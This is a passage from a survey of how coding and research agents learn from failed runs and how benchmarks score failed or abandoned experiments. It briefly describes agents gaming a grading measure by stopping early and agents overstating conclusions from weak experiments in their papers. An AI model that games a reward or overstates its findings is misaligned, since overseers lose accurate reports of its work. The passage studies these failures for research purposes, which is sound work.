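Cutting mistakes could also remove examples of how to respond to them. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of command-line agents, notes that training data contains too few recoverable failures, such as version conflicts and rollbacks, and that keeping only successful runs can remove the steps that teach diagnosis.

In *Terminal-World* (2026), which trains command-line agents, removing failed runs hurt the student model more than using a smaller dataset did. Training the student to avoid failed runs by giving them a negative loss hurt it even more. The researchers think failed runs cover harder tasks and contain more error correction, but the experiment does not separate the effects of the two.

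In the JetBrains experiments, the student's success rate fell from 32.2% to 29.4% when Slinko and colleagues also masked steps flagged as harmful in the successful runs, although the critic had flagged only 4.1% of the steps in those runs. The student may have lost useful examples of trying a fix and correcting it. The critic may also have flagged good steps, and some of the drop could be random variation between training runs.

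Other evidence favors cutting or filtering runs. Han and colleagues removed repeated tests and abandoned edits from runs, and student models trained on the result did better than those trained on the originals, though other changes may have helped. In *Dockerless* (2026), training on all 16,000 runs in a pool brought no improvement over the base model on any of three benchmarks. Training on the best 4,000, chosen by a model that grades runs, gave 60.6% on SWE-bench Verified, against 58.2% for a random 4,000. But the agents worked without a properly set-up environment for each project, so their runs may have contained few useful responses to failing tests.

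Peng and colleagues train their browser agent first on only the shortest successful run of each task, because it contains less "recovery noise". They leave teaching the agent to recover from mistakes to later reinforcement learning.

Masking a mistake does not remove the agent's response to it. Orchard's selection discards more useful work, because the prompt tells the teacher to keep its estimate low after the critical mistake. If the agent then diagnoses the problem well but runs out of turns, this selection will probably exclude the diagnosis from training, while step rejection can keep it.

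Another option is to choose whole runs by how the agent responds to errors. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) uses a judge to drop runs where the agent repeats the same command or ignores error messages, and keep runs where it understands the error and changes its approach. The reviewing instructions in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) likewise state that success or failure alone does not determine whether a run is worth training on.

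For a developer with many failed runs, masking is the safer method to start with because it keeps the most context and the most recovery steps. The critic should label a wrong patch separately from the test that exposes it, and a program can mask exact repeats that the critic misses. It is better to leave successful runs whole until a trial on the developer's own data shows that masking parts of them helps. That trial should also measure how often the student changes its approach after a failed test, because the overall success rate can rise even if the student gets worse at recovering.

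## How research agents decide when to repair, reuse or drop a failed experiment

A developer choosing training data can sort failures after the runs end, but an agent that runs machine-learning experiments must decide after each failure whether to repair the program, build on the result or drop the idea. Many such agents keep their attempts in a tree, and the rule that picks the next attempt effectively grades the failures.

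### How AIDE searches a tree of programs

Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, describe an agent that many later systems build on. It looks for the program with the best score on validation data, meaning data held back from training. Each *node* in the tree is a complete Python script, and each link leads from a script to a revised version of it. A fixed rule chooses among three actions:

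- *Draft* a new script from scratch, until the tree has a set number of drafts.
- *Debug* a script that crashed, using its error log and keeping its overall approach.
- *Improve* the best working script with exactly one change, such as a different optimizer.

If a repaired script also crashes, AIDE tries again up to a set depth and then leaves that branch. Like a step limit, this depth limit counts attempts regardless of what the agent learns from them.

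In AIDE, the model writes each new script after reading a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the whole history. The summary includes their scores, settings and some debugging hints. At the end, AIDE returns the script with the highest validation score.

### Crashes, worse scores and refuted ideas

A crash produces no score. It is evidence about the code or the installed software, but not about the idea behind the experiment.

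A script that runs without crashing but scores worse than its parent tests only one version of the idea. The idea may still be good if the script has a silent bug, trains too briefly or uses poor settings. The drop may also be due to chance, since training the same model twice rarely gives exactly the same score.

An experiment can refute a hypothesis only if the test was fair, which means that the code did what the agent intended and the difference in score is larger than chance would explain. AIDE's rule of one change at a time helps because it leaves fewer possible reasons for a drop in score. But a search that compares only scores can't distinguish a fair test of a bad idea from a poor test of a good one, because both can get the same score.

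### A tree with six nodes

Suppose AIDE has to recognize handwritten letters and starts with two drafts.

| Node | Parent | Action | Accuracy | What the search keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Draft a small network | 0.80 | Idea and score |
| 2 | None | Draft a large pretrained network | Crash: the library rejects an argument | The error, for the repair in node 3 |
| 3 | 2 | Debug: correct the argument | 0.86 | The script, as the base for nodes 4 and 5 |
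| 4 | 3 | Improve: add mirrored copies of the images | 0.84 | Idea and score |
| 5 | 3 | Improve: lower the learning rate | 0.88 | The script, as the base for node 6 |
| 6 | 5 | Improve: train for longer | 0.89 | The script, as the final answer |

AIDE automatically makes a second attempt at node 2 after it crashes, and that attempt leads to the best branch. When node 4 gives a negative result, AIDE returns to node 3 and tries something else instead of retrying node 4.

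Mirroring was a bad choice because it turns a "b" into a "d". Small rotations might still help, but the summary contains only the idea and its score of 0.84. From that, the model could infer why mirroring failed, or it could conclude that extra images don't help and never try rotations.

An agent can use the details of a failure, such as the error message or the reason for a low score, to write a better script, or it can use only the fact that something failed and use the rest of its budget elsewhere. To show that the details helped, a study must change what the agent learns about its failures while keeping the budget and the search rule the same.

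### ML-Master's limits on repair and improvement

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *ML-Master*, keep AIDE's three actions but no longer always build on the best script. Their search moves down the tree by choosing the child $v$ with the highest value of

$$\text{UCT}(v) = \frac{Q_v}{N_v} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N_v}}$$

where $Q_v$ is the total reward from that branch, $N_v$ and $N_{\text{parent}}$ count visits to the node and its parent, and $C$ is a constant. The first term favours branches that have paid off, and the second favours branches that the search has rarely tried.

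A defective script scores −1. A working script earns 1 point for beating the best score so far, 1 for repairing its parent's fault and 1 for completing a round of improvement. Without the point for completing a round, node 2 in the example would score −1, node 3 would score 2 and node 4 would score 0. A negative result therefore scores higher than a crash, and the point for a successful repair cancels the penalty for the crash before it. However, a repair that fixes one error and exposes another scores −1, the same as a blind retry.

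ML-Master counts an improvement as failed if it raises the score by less than 0.1% over the best earlier script on the same path. It stops expanding a node after the fourth such failure. A debugging sequence ends after three attempts, and the search closes any node that follows more than 20 consecutive debugging steps. The 0.1% threshold is so small that, with 1,000 validation images and an accuracy of 0.86, one more correct image is enough to pass it, so chance will often decide whether an improvement counts as failed.

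ML-Master won a medal in 29.3% of the 75 past data-science competitions in the MLE-bench benchmark. AIDE won one in 14.7% with the same language model, though Liu and colleagues ran AIDE only once. They report no ablations, so the gain could come from the limits, the new selection rule, the parallel search or ML-Master's memory.

That memory gives each new script notes and execution feedback from its parent and from nodes at the same depth in other branches. In principle, a failure in one branch can then inform scripts in another. But Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026) found in *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* that ML-Master recorded crashes as bugs without passing on the reason. When they instructed it to tune its models more thoroughly, its scripts hit an incompatibility between two libraries, and in one run the same error occurred up to 12 times in a row. They also describe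 its reward as negative for any script that fails to set a new best score. If the code works that way, it penalizes a negative result as much as a crash, so anyone reusing the reward should check the code.

### Sharing one branch's crash with the others

According to Au and colleagues, AIDE shows the actual error only to the script written to repair a crash, so other branches repeat the mistake. In one AIDE run, only 2 of 74 scripts worked because the others all passed an argument that the installed version of LightGBM, a machine-learning library, no longer accepted.

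To help scripts avoid and fix known bugs, the system keeps a shared registry. When a script crashes, the system adds a short record of the error's type and the approach that caused it. When another script gets past the same problem, the system adds the fix. Every new script starts with a list of forbidden patterns and known fixes, and a script written to repair a bug also gets the records most relevant to that bug.

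Au and colleagues tested the registry on nine prediction tasks with tabular data. They ran each agent ten times per task, with GPT-5-mini as the language model and two hours per run. A gold medal means a score in the top 10% of the human leaderboard.

| Measure | Without registry | With registry |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE scripts that repeat a bug from the same run | 46.0% | 7.8% |
| AIDE scripts that run without error | 54.7% | 79.0% |
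| AIDE bugs fixed at the first attempt | 41.4% | 72.4% |
| AIDE runs with a valid result | 73 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| AIDE gold medals | 22 | 38 |
| ML-Master gold medals | 18 | 29 |

This is good evidence that the information in a crash helps later work. With the same model and time limit, the agents repaired bugs more reliably once they had the records. ML-Master produced a valid result in all 90 runs even without the registry, so its extra medals did not come from rescuing runs that would have produced none.

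The registry's own contribution is harder to measure, partly because the same intervention also abandons any branch that times out or leaves an empty log, which saves time without using the details of the failure. With the registry, 69% of AIDE runs had a valid result from their first script, compared with 3% without it. Lessons from crashes in the same run can't explain this gap, because the first script runs before any of them. The registry may have held entries from earlier runs, or something else may have differed between the two conditions. Entries from earlier runs would still be lessons from failures, but the comparison would then overstate what an agent can learn within one run.

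Across runs, the number of working scripts was also only weakly correlated with the final score (0.22). The registry stores crashes, so it would share the fix from node 2 but record nothing about the mirrored images in node 4.

Au and colleagues also tested a change that uses no error messages. It gives each candidate script a probability distribution for its quality, draws a random value from each distribution and expands the script with the highest draw. A crash counts as zero, and a working script counts for more the better it scores. This left 15 of 90 runs without a valid result, compared with 33 of 90 for a version of AIDE that had the same number of drafts. The model received no new information about why scripts failed, so the improvement shows only that the search chose better which scripts to expand.

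### Explaining a failure before acting on it

*One Reflection Is Not Enough* (Ma, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents SAGE, an agent that takes a research topic and produces experiments and a paper. Most such agents respond to a failed experiment by writing a single reflection, which can misidentify the cause. SAGE compares several possible causes before responding to the failure.

If an experiment measured nothing, SAGE repairs the code. Otherwise, a language model proposes three to five explanations for the poor result, cites evidence for each one, and classifies each as a flaw in the method or in the experimental design. A separate critic checks the evidence and scores how serious each flaw is. A fixed rule then turns the top explanation into an action: accept the result, adjust a detail, revise the method, redesign the experiment or abandon the hypothesis.

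For node 4, the candidate explanations might be that mirroring turns some letters into others, that the network needed longer training, or that the drop was due to chance. If the critic ranked the first explanation highest, SAGE would revise the method, perhaps by replacing mirroring with small rotations.

To protect negative results, SAGE also has another judge decide whether the experiment produced valid evidence. If the judge answers yes with a confidence of at least 0.6, SAGE cannot abandon the hypothesis and must refine the work instead. This keeps SAGE from discarding a weak but genuine result as if the experiment had broken. However, the rule also protects a hypothesis that a sound experiment has refuted, so SAGE may keep refining an idea it should drop. When SAGE does abandon a hypothesis, it records what failed and rejects new proposals that are too similar.

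In one forecasting project, SAGE first repaired a program that contained no experiment. The new version ran, but its error values were implausibly high, and SAGE traced them to a wrong denominator in the error measure. A search that compared only scores would have recorded the forecasting method as poor, when the fault was in the measurement.

Ma and colleagues compared SAGE with the same pipeline using a single reflection, on 12 topics and with the same model and spending limits. SAGE obtained at least one relevant measurement on 11 topics, and the baseline on 5. On two of the six extra topics, the baseline failed because of a fault in the surrounding software or a failed call to the model. Ma and colleagues exclude these two, which leaves SAGE with 9 of 10 topics and the baseline with 5 of 10.

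On the other four extra topics, the baseline's program was broken or measured nothing useful. One had a syntax error caused by stray text. Persistent code repair might have fixed some of these programs without any ranking of explanations. The baseline also made at most two repair attempts per topic, while SAGE often made three or more, so part of SAGE's gain may come from the extra attempts.

The ablation addresses this, but only roughly. A model judge scored the finished papers out of 10.

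| Version | Range of scores |
|---|---|
| Full SAGE | 5 to 8 |
| Without the separate critic | 5 to 7 |
| With a single explanation | 3 to 7 |
| With code repair only | 0 to 6 |

The order suggests that comparing explanations helps, but the ranges overlap, and Ma and colleagues give no averages. The first row also conflicts with their main results, where one of SAGE's 11 papers scored 4. Getting a measurement is also a low standard. A stricter judge applying conference standards gave papers from both systems only 2 or 3 out of 10.

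### A search policy that an agent found by rewriting itself

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let an agent rewrite the code of a simplified version of AIDE. The system tested each new version on a set of research tasks and kept it if it scored higher on hidden data than the best version so far. In eight days, the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven.

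The original version always improves the best script. The final version labels each draft with one of five strategies, such as "conservative" or "aggressive rewrite", and revised scripts inherit the label. At each step it picks a strategy, favouring those that have done well or been tried only a few times, and improves the best script with that label. Every five steps, it also continues the best script overall under a different strategy, so the search can leave a dead end without discarding the work so far.

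When at least 15% of a run's scripts have bugs, the final version also adds recent error messages, up to three, to the prompts for new drafts and improvements. In the six-node example, one of the six scripts crashed (17%), so later prompts would include the error from node 2.

The final version beat the original on four benchmarks that weren't used in the selection. On MLE-bench, for instance, its average position on the human leaderboard rose from the 68th to the 72nd percentile. It also matched or beat an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that the gains can't be traced to single changes. The final version's prompts were also about 7 to 50 times shorter by the end of a run, depending on the benchmark, which leaves money for more attempts. The results show that the final version as a whole used its budget better, but not that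 the memory for errors helped.

Simple restart rules lowered the grade in two rejected rewrites. A rule for choosing between further refinement and a fresh start lowered it by 0.078, more than the 0.075 gained from all seven accepted changes together. A rule that explored more whenever progress stalled lowered it by 0.040. Each idea was tested in only one version, so a better design might still work.

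### Predicting a result instead of running the experiment

An agent can avoid some failures by predicting them with a model trained on past runs, including failed ones. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict what a script would print, including error messages, training logs and the validation score. They trained it on 497,056 logged scripts, of which 52% had crashed and 7% had run out of time.

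At each step, the agent writes four candidate scripts, uses the predictions to choose, revise or combine them, and runs only the resulting script. If the prediction's confidence is high enough, an optional gate skips even that run, and the agent continues from the predicted output. The agent always runs a script whose predicted score is the best so far, and never runs one that it expects to run out of time.

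On 1,700 new scripts, the predicted output matched the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best larger model that was only prompted. In full searches without the gate, the five ways of using the predictions raised AIDE's average leaderboard percentile from 45.4 to between 47.1 and 52.1, though the smaller gains are within the margin of error. Adding the gate cut the time spent running real experiments by 30% to 40% with little change in the results. In a separate test, the gate used 19% less of this time than random skipping and reached a similar final score.

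In another experiment, Ko and colleagues tested the effect of the feedback's content. Starting from the same 150 points in the search, they gave the agent either the candidate scripts alone or the scripts with their predicted output. With the predicted output, the average percentile rose from 13.0 to 15.4 when a judge compared scripts in pairs, from 10.4 to 15.3 when the agent revised one script repeatedly, and from 14.0 to 20.6 when it combined several scripts. The predicted error messages and logs therefore helped the agent write or choose better scripts, but the test does not show how much of the gain came from predicted crashes and how much from predicted scores.

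The predictor is less suited to close comparisons. Ko and colleagues count a predicted score as correct if it is within 5% of the real one, and 78.1% of the scripts met that standard. Node 4's accuracy of 0.84 is only 2.3% below its parent's 0.86, so a correct prediction might not show whether mirroring helped or hurt. Timeouts were the hardest outcome to predict. The main tests used new scripts for the same 17 tasks as the training data. On three unfamiliar tasks, the match with real output was 53.3%.

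### What each system would do with nodes 2 and 4

| System | Crash in node 2 | Negative result in node 4 |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Repairs it, up to the depth limit | Keeps the idea and score, and returns to node 3 |
| ML-Master | Gives −1 and up to three repair attempts | Gives 0 and counts one failed improvement |
| Bug registry | Sends the error and its fix to every later script | Adds nothing |
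| SAGE | Repairs the code | Ranks the possible reasons, then revises the method or design |
| Self-improved AIDE | Adds the error to later prompts if bugs are frequent | May move on to another strategy |
| MLE-World | May predict the error before the script runs | May predict the score and skip the run |

The evidence that the content of a failure helps is much stronger for crashes than for negative results. Lessons from crashes are easier to reuse, because an argument that a function rejects will fail in every branch, and a single run can confirm the fix. A negative result may hold only for one model and one group of settings. Only SAGE systematically looks for the cause of a negative result, and its ablation is too coarse to show how much this step contributes.

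A direct test would be to run the same tree search twice with the same budget. One run would receive the idea and score from each negative result, and the other would also receive the most likely reason for the failure and the evidence for it. If the reasons help, the second run should repeat fewer failed ideas and still try their promising variants. But agents may ignore what they receive. When Au and colleagues put a misleading data analysis into AIDE's prompt, it affected the choice of input features in only 5% of cases.

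A grader of such a tree can ask the same questions about an abandoned node as about any failed step, such as whether the result was new and whether the agent used it. For a negative result, the grader also has to check that the script tested the intended idea and that the drop in score was larger than the usual variation between training runs. The grader can't check either from the score alone, so the agent has to save the code, the logs and its reason for abandoning the idea.

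## How research benchmarks score failed and abandoned experiments

Many benchmarks for research agents grade one result and don't use the code, logs or reasons behind a failed experiment. A failure therefore affects the score only through the time it took. Newer benchmarks also score the process. They can usually detect a crash, but they less reliably distinguish a useful negative result from a useless one.

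### Grading only the submission

*MLE-bench* (2024), the set of past data-science competitions behind the AIDE and ML-Master results, is the best-known example. The agent works for up to 24 hours and, as *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) describes, produces a file of predictions. Grading code scores the file, and the score's place on a saved copy of the human leaderboard determines whether it earns a bronze, silver or gold medal. As on SWE-bench, the steps that led to the result do not affect the grade.

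Benchmarks of this kind differ in whether they grade the agent's best result or its last one. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, a benchmark of machine-learning research problems, first used the best:

$$P = \max_{t}\ \text{perf}(C_t)$$

Here $\text{perf}(C_t)$ is the test score of the code after iteration $t$. Under this rule, a bad idea doesn't lower the agent's score, even if the agent tries it last. But the highest test score also rises by chance as the number of attempts grows, so the rule favours agents that try more often. In a larger version from May 2026, Zou and colleagues pick the code with the best validation score and test only that.

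Agents often don't go back to a better earlier version after a bad experiment, and grading the last result penalizes them for it. In *From Trajectories to Evidence*, Zhuang, Lao and colleagues (2026) had an agent adapt methods from 30 papers to a recommendation model at the video company Kuaishou. A later round beat the first for 26 methods, but the last round was worse than an earlier one for 22.

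### Scores for direction, execution and feedback

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), who are not the CodeTracer group, score the process without a judge in *Beyond Final Scores*. They ran seven models three times each on 36 tasks, such as speeding up a program or improving a model's training. Each task starts from working but deliberately weak code, and an automatic verifier scores every version from 0 to 1. The agent must commit its code after each iteration, so every iteration gets a score.

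The first measure, solution framing, depends on $h_i$, the best score up to round $i$:

$$C_1 = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} h_i + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=6}^{10} h_i + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=11}^{20} h_i\right)$$

If a run ends before round 20, its best score fills the remaining rounds. A crash and a negative result affect $C_1$ equally, because each leaves the best score unchanged for one more round.

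The second measure, execution, does separate them:

$$C_2 = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} g_i\, d(n_i)$$

$I$ is the set of rounds after the starting version. The gate $g_i$ is 1 if the committed code runs and passes any correctness check, and 0 otherwise. The discount $d$ depends on $n_i$, the number of failed builds before the commit. It is 1 with no failures, 0.85 after one, 0.70 after two, 0.60 after three, and 0.50 after four or more. Failures caused by the environment, such as a missing compiler, don't count. A disappointing score therefore doesn't reduce the credit for a working experiment, but committed code that crashes gets no credit.

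The third measure, feedback control, covers what happens after a setback, meaning a drop in score of more than 0.01:

$$q = \frac{\rho}{L}\,D, \qquad C_3 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(A_1 + \bar q)$$

$A_1$ is the share of the run's best score that the final version retains. For each setback, $\rho$ is the share of the lost score that the agent regains, and $L$ is the number of rounds it needs. $D$ lies between 0.5 and 1 and falls if the agent tests extra candidates between commits. $\bar q$ is the average of $q$ over all setbacks. An agent that regains the whole lost score in the next round, with no extra tests, earns $q = 1$, so a single failed experiment need not be penalized. If there are no setbacks, $C_3$ equals $A_1$.

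| Model | Mean final score | Rounds with build errors | Best score kept | Rounds with a new setback | Recovery credit | Rounds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.739 | 3.9% | 98.1% | 8.4% | 71.1% | 11.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.682 | 8.9% | 95.8% | 6.7% | 70.3% | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.663 | 0.8% | 95.9% | 13.4% | 61.4% | 10.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.652 | 17.6% | 98.8% | 6.9% | 32.3% | 2.5 |
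| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0.587 | 8.5% | 93.2% | 7.7% | 52.9% | 5.2 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 0.572 | 17.1% | 96.2% | 5.2% | 52.0% | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.502 | 14.5% | 80.4% | 7.0% | 54.2% | 4.9 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached similar final scores and the same $C_1$ of 0.555. GPT-5.5 was better at execution (0.958 against 0.889), and Gemini appeared better at feedback control ($C_3$, 0.920 against 0.858). But Gemini ran only 2.5 rounds on average and recovered poorly from the few setbacks it had, so its high $C_3$ comes mostly from stopping early. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can score well on a short run without ever showing that it can recover. A training reward based on $C_3$ alone could therefore teach an agent to stop experimenting after its first success.

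Execution scores also varied little across the models, from 0.880 to 0.967. In the model-development tasks, execution averaged 0.985, while feedback control averaged only 0.743. Getting an experiment to run is rarely the hard part of those tasks, so a grader needs another way to tell good experiments from bad ones.

### Counting the experiments that run

The first version of *FML-bench* reports a step success rate, which is the number of iterations that run without error and produce a valid result, divided by the number the agent carried out. A separate completion rate shows whether the agent used all its assigned iterations. The May version combines the two into a valid step ratio, the share of 100 assigned steps that avoid errors, timeouts and violations of the task's rules. Both versions count a negative result as valid.

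Zou and colleagues compared six agents on 18 tasks, using the same language model and code editor for all of them. AIDE had the highest valid step ratio, 0.889, but came third in average improvement. The AI Scientist v2, which searches a tree of experiments, had the lowest ratio, 0.734, and the largest improvement. Across all 324 runs, the correlation between the ratio and improvement was only 0.09 and not statistically significant. This shows that the ratio is a poor measure of research skill. Crashes may still do harm, since pooling tasks whose typical improvements range from almost nothing to more than 0.9 could hide their effect.

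Both versions also measure how widely the agent's valid programs differ from one another, so a negative result from a new direction earns some credit and a crash earns none. In the first version, more varied programs were associated with better results on several tasks, but in the larger study the same measure had no significant correlation with improvement (0.09).

A series of failures can be useful to an agent even if nobody examines the cause of each one. Zou and colleagues built an agent that accepts only improvements at first, then switches to exploring several branches after a set number of steps without progress. Crashes and negative results both count towards that number. The agent's average improvement was 0.208, compared with 0.193 for the best of the other six agents, but this difference is small compared with the variation between tasks.

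### Measuring how well a model chooses experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates choosing experiments from coding them. The tested model acts as a Researcher that describes experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, runs the experiments. Each run has 40 hours on one GPU. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, with at least two on each of the eight tasks.

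The main measure is the *compute multiplier*:

$$\text{multiplier} = \frac{\text{GPU hours the expert needs to reach score } s}{\text{GPU hours the model needs to reach score } s}$$

The score $s$ is the lower of the two runs' final scores. The comparison counts the higher-scoring run's hours only until it first reached $s$, and it counts the other run's whole budget. Jaffe and Sherburn compare models far from human level with other models and convert the result. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, so it needed less than half the experts' computing time.

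A well-chosen experiment with a negative result earns no direct credit, but it can raise a model's multiplier if it saves more time than it takes. Suppose an expert needs all 40 hours to reach their final score. A model spends 4 hours finding out that a method doesn't work, which saves it 10 hours of refining that method, and it passes the expert's score at hour 20, for a multiplier of 2. Without the experiment, it would have needed 26 hours, for a multiplier of about 1.5. If the negative result had saved no time, the 4 hours spent on it would have lowered the multiplier.

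This measure grades whole runs in hindsight, so it cannot show which experiments were worth running. Jaffe and Sherburn do reduce the effect of luck by running each model six times per task. If a model ends below the expert, the measure treats it as having used the full budget, however quickly it worked. A negative result then improves the model's grade only if it helps raise the final score.

In the transcripts, the humans with the strongest runs first measured how much scores varied between identical training runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment and usually cancelled runs only because of bugs. The humans typically changed one thing at a time, which makes a drop in score easier to explain, as with AIDE.

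When a modified setup made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, the model commonly wrote down numerical predictions in advance, along with conditions for stopping an experiment early. It used compute 1.38 times as efficiently, but the confidence interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1, which would mean no gain. Even if there was no gain, the predictions are useful to a grader because they record what the agent expected before it knew the result.

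### Negative results from weak experiments

*TasteVal* gives the agent a fixed problem and a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without such a score. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as conference submissions and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

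One question was how to detect when new data differ from the data that a model for tabular data was built to handle. Within 14 hours, the agent ruled out all six approaches it considered, using small tests with artificial changes to the data. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work, although it had 110 hours left before the original deadline to design a stronger test or start again. The reviewer called the step from a few failed signals to that conclusion "a huge leap".

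The other agent, which studied how to control a language model's persona, planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. It later compared that method with a rival, using the same training budget for both, and the result overturned its main claim. The agent then narrowed the paper instead of rethinking the project. Both agents reran experiments and added checks, but neither started over, even though their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision.

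These agents did well at what *FML-bench* counts. They fixed their own GPU problems and ran hundreds of experiments, and each weak test that ran would have counted toward a valid step ratio. The expert reviewers saw that the tests were too weak to justify dropping the ideas.

Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents also had to submit something, which may have encouraged them to turn failures into a negative finding. A rerun of the first project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software showed many of the same problems. Newer models may do better, since Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.30 on *TasteVal*, compared with 0.84 for Opus 4.8. But that benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can abandon a whole line of research.

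### Turning negative results into records

An expert review takes days. Zhuang and colleagues automate part of the judgment by deciding which claims from a run are reliable enough to keep. A round must first pass four checks:

- The code implements the intended change.
- The run finishes.
- The comparison follows the evaluation rules.
- The adapted method keeps the defining idea of the original paper.

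A round that fails any check stays in the log for debugging, but no claim can rest on it.

The system then groups the valid rounds that address the same change and gives the claim one of three labels. A *Repair* is a change that demonstrably helped under stated conditions. A *Guard* is a warning based on a failure whose cause the evidence supports. The system marks everything else *Withheld*, including valid experiments whose results have no clear explanation.

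For example, one model had a component that stayed almost inactive. Three attempts to fix it failed on four datasets, and the last also lowered accuracy. The system recorded a Guard against further blind tuning, with advice to check whether the training signal reached the component. In another case, the agent reduced a starting value tenfold, but almost nothing changed. The cause of the original problem remained unclear, so the system withheld the claim.

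This scheme comes closer than the others to separating a crash, an inconclusive result and an informative failure. However, of the 14 claims, only one became a Guard, while eight became Repairs and five were Withheld. The same language model handled both generation and checking, so both steps could miss the same errors. The researchers tested eight cases of reusing a change from an earlier run but none of using a Guard, so there is no evidence yet that Guard warnings improve later work.

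### Two agents with the same final score

Suppose two agents start from code that scores 0.60 and finish with the same program, which scores 0.80. The first runs three experiments that each score 0.55 and uses them to find the right change. The second commits three versions that crash and each get a verifier score of 0, before its fourth version works. For *TasteVal*, suppose a full experiment takes 4 GPU hours, a crash takes 20 minutes, and the expert scored 0.78 after its 40 hours.

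| Scheme | Three negative results | Three crashes | Higher rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MLE-bench* | Same medal | Same medal | Tie |
| *Beyond Final Scores*, framing | 0.75 | 0.75 | Tie |
| *Beyond Final Scores*, execution | 1.00 | 0.25 | Negative results |
| *Beyond Final Scores*, feedback control | 0.67 | 0.67 | Tie |
| *FML-bench*, step success rate | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | Negative results |
| *TasteVal*, compute multiplier | 2.5 | 8 | Crashes |
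| Evidence records | Up to three Guards and one Repair | One Repair at most | Negative results, if the evidence is clear |

The *TasteVal* ranking may be fair, even though it looks wrong. If all three crashes came from bugs in implementing the idea that eventually worked, the second agent chose the right experiment at the start. The fixed coding agent would normally repair such bugs itself. If each crash came at the end of a 4-hour run, both agents would score 2.5.

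Both agents get the same feedback control score because each needs three rounds to recover. The score also depends on when the agents commit. If the first agent committed a return to the original code after each of its first two negative results, its feedback control score would rise to 1.00 and its framing score would fall to 0.72. If the second agent fixed its three crashes before committing anything, and the crashes counted as failed builds, it would score 0.79 for framing, 0.60 for execution and 1.00 for feedback control. It would then beat the first agent on two of the three measures. These measures therefore need a strict rule for when agents commit.

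### Whether a negative result helped

A third agent might also score 0.55 three times, but on experiments whose results it could have predicted, and then find the right change for unrelated reasons. Its numerical scores in the table would all be the same as the first agent's. None of the schemes measures how much a particular negative result contributed to what the agent did next.

An experiment by Li and colleagues comes close. Around the middle of a run, they restarted the agent from the same code but erased its conversation, notes and code comments. They then compared the next committed version with the one from the agent that kept its memory:

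$$\Delta S = S^{\text{memory}} - S^{\text{erased}}$$

Memory helped six of the seven models, by 0.036 for Claude Opus 4.7 and up to 0.145 for LongCat-2.0. In a task about sorting numbers, GPT-5.5 had abandoned a method that scored poorly, but it returned to that method after its memory was erased. In other cases, memory preserved a wrong conclusion or kept the agent close to a mediocre solution.

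The erasure removed lessons from successes as well as failures, so $\Delta S$ does not measure the value of the negative results alone. A researcher could measure that value by deleting only the records of failed experiments and restarting the agent many times with and without them. The first agent should do worse without its records, and the third should do about equally well with or without them.

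Checking whether a result was predictable takes less compute than restarting. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the description and the earlier results. The average error has fallen to about halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the minimum that random variation allows. A grader could use such predictions, or the agent's own, to find experiments whose outcome was already clear. An unexpected result would still need the usual checks for noise and bugs.

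## Checking a grader before relying on it

The graders described so far grade the same steps differently, and few of their developers tested whether a high score for a failed step means the step helped. Anyone who wants to use one can run six checks, listed roughly from least to most effort.

| Check | What it needs | Tried in published work? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the judge blame the cause or the symptom? | Labelled runs | In part |
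| How often does it find the right step? | Labelled runs | Yes, for failed runs |
| Does its score follow the information? | Pairs of edited logs | The method, but not this pair |
| Does removing the step change the outcome? | Hundreds of reruns | For other kinds of step |
| Does the grader work in its intended use? | A small training run | Yes |
| What does the trained agent do differently? | Runs from before and after training | Isolated cases |

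### Cause or symptom

A judge looking for the mistake in the invented run may name step 5, where the tests failed, instead of step 4, where the agent wrote the wrong patch. It then penalizes the most useful failure in the run and does not penalize the wrong patch that caused it.

*AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) asked eight models to find the critical step in 400 short synthetic traces. The models named the exact step in only 9% to 15% of traces but came within one step in 77% to 94%. Picking at random among the right step and its two neighbours in those near or exact cases would have given the exact step in about 26% to 31% of all traces, so the misses probably have a systematic cause. The models may have named the result that revealed the error instead of the decision that caused it, which was the step marked in the answer key. They may also have counted steps from one while the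 key counted from zero. The study does not separate these explanations.

The same confusion occurs in real runs. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) score each step for errors using a language model's internal representations. In one run, an agent submitted code that looped over a missing search result, but the crash message in the next step received the highest error score. The researchers then passed part of each later step's score back to the earlier steps it drew on. This raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6% on a set of short runs, but only from 33.3% to 34.5% on a set of longer ones, so scoring late symptoms explains only some of the method's mistakes.

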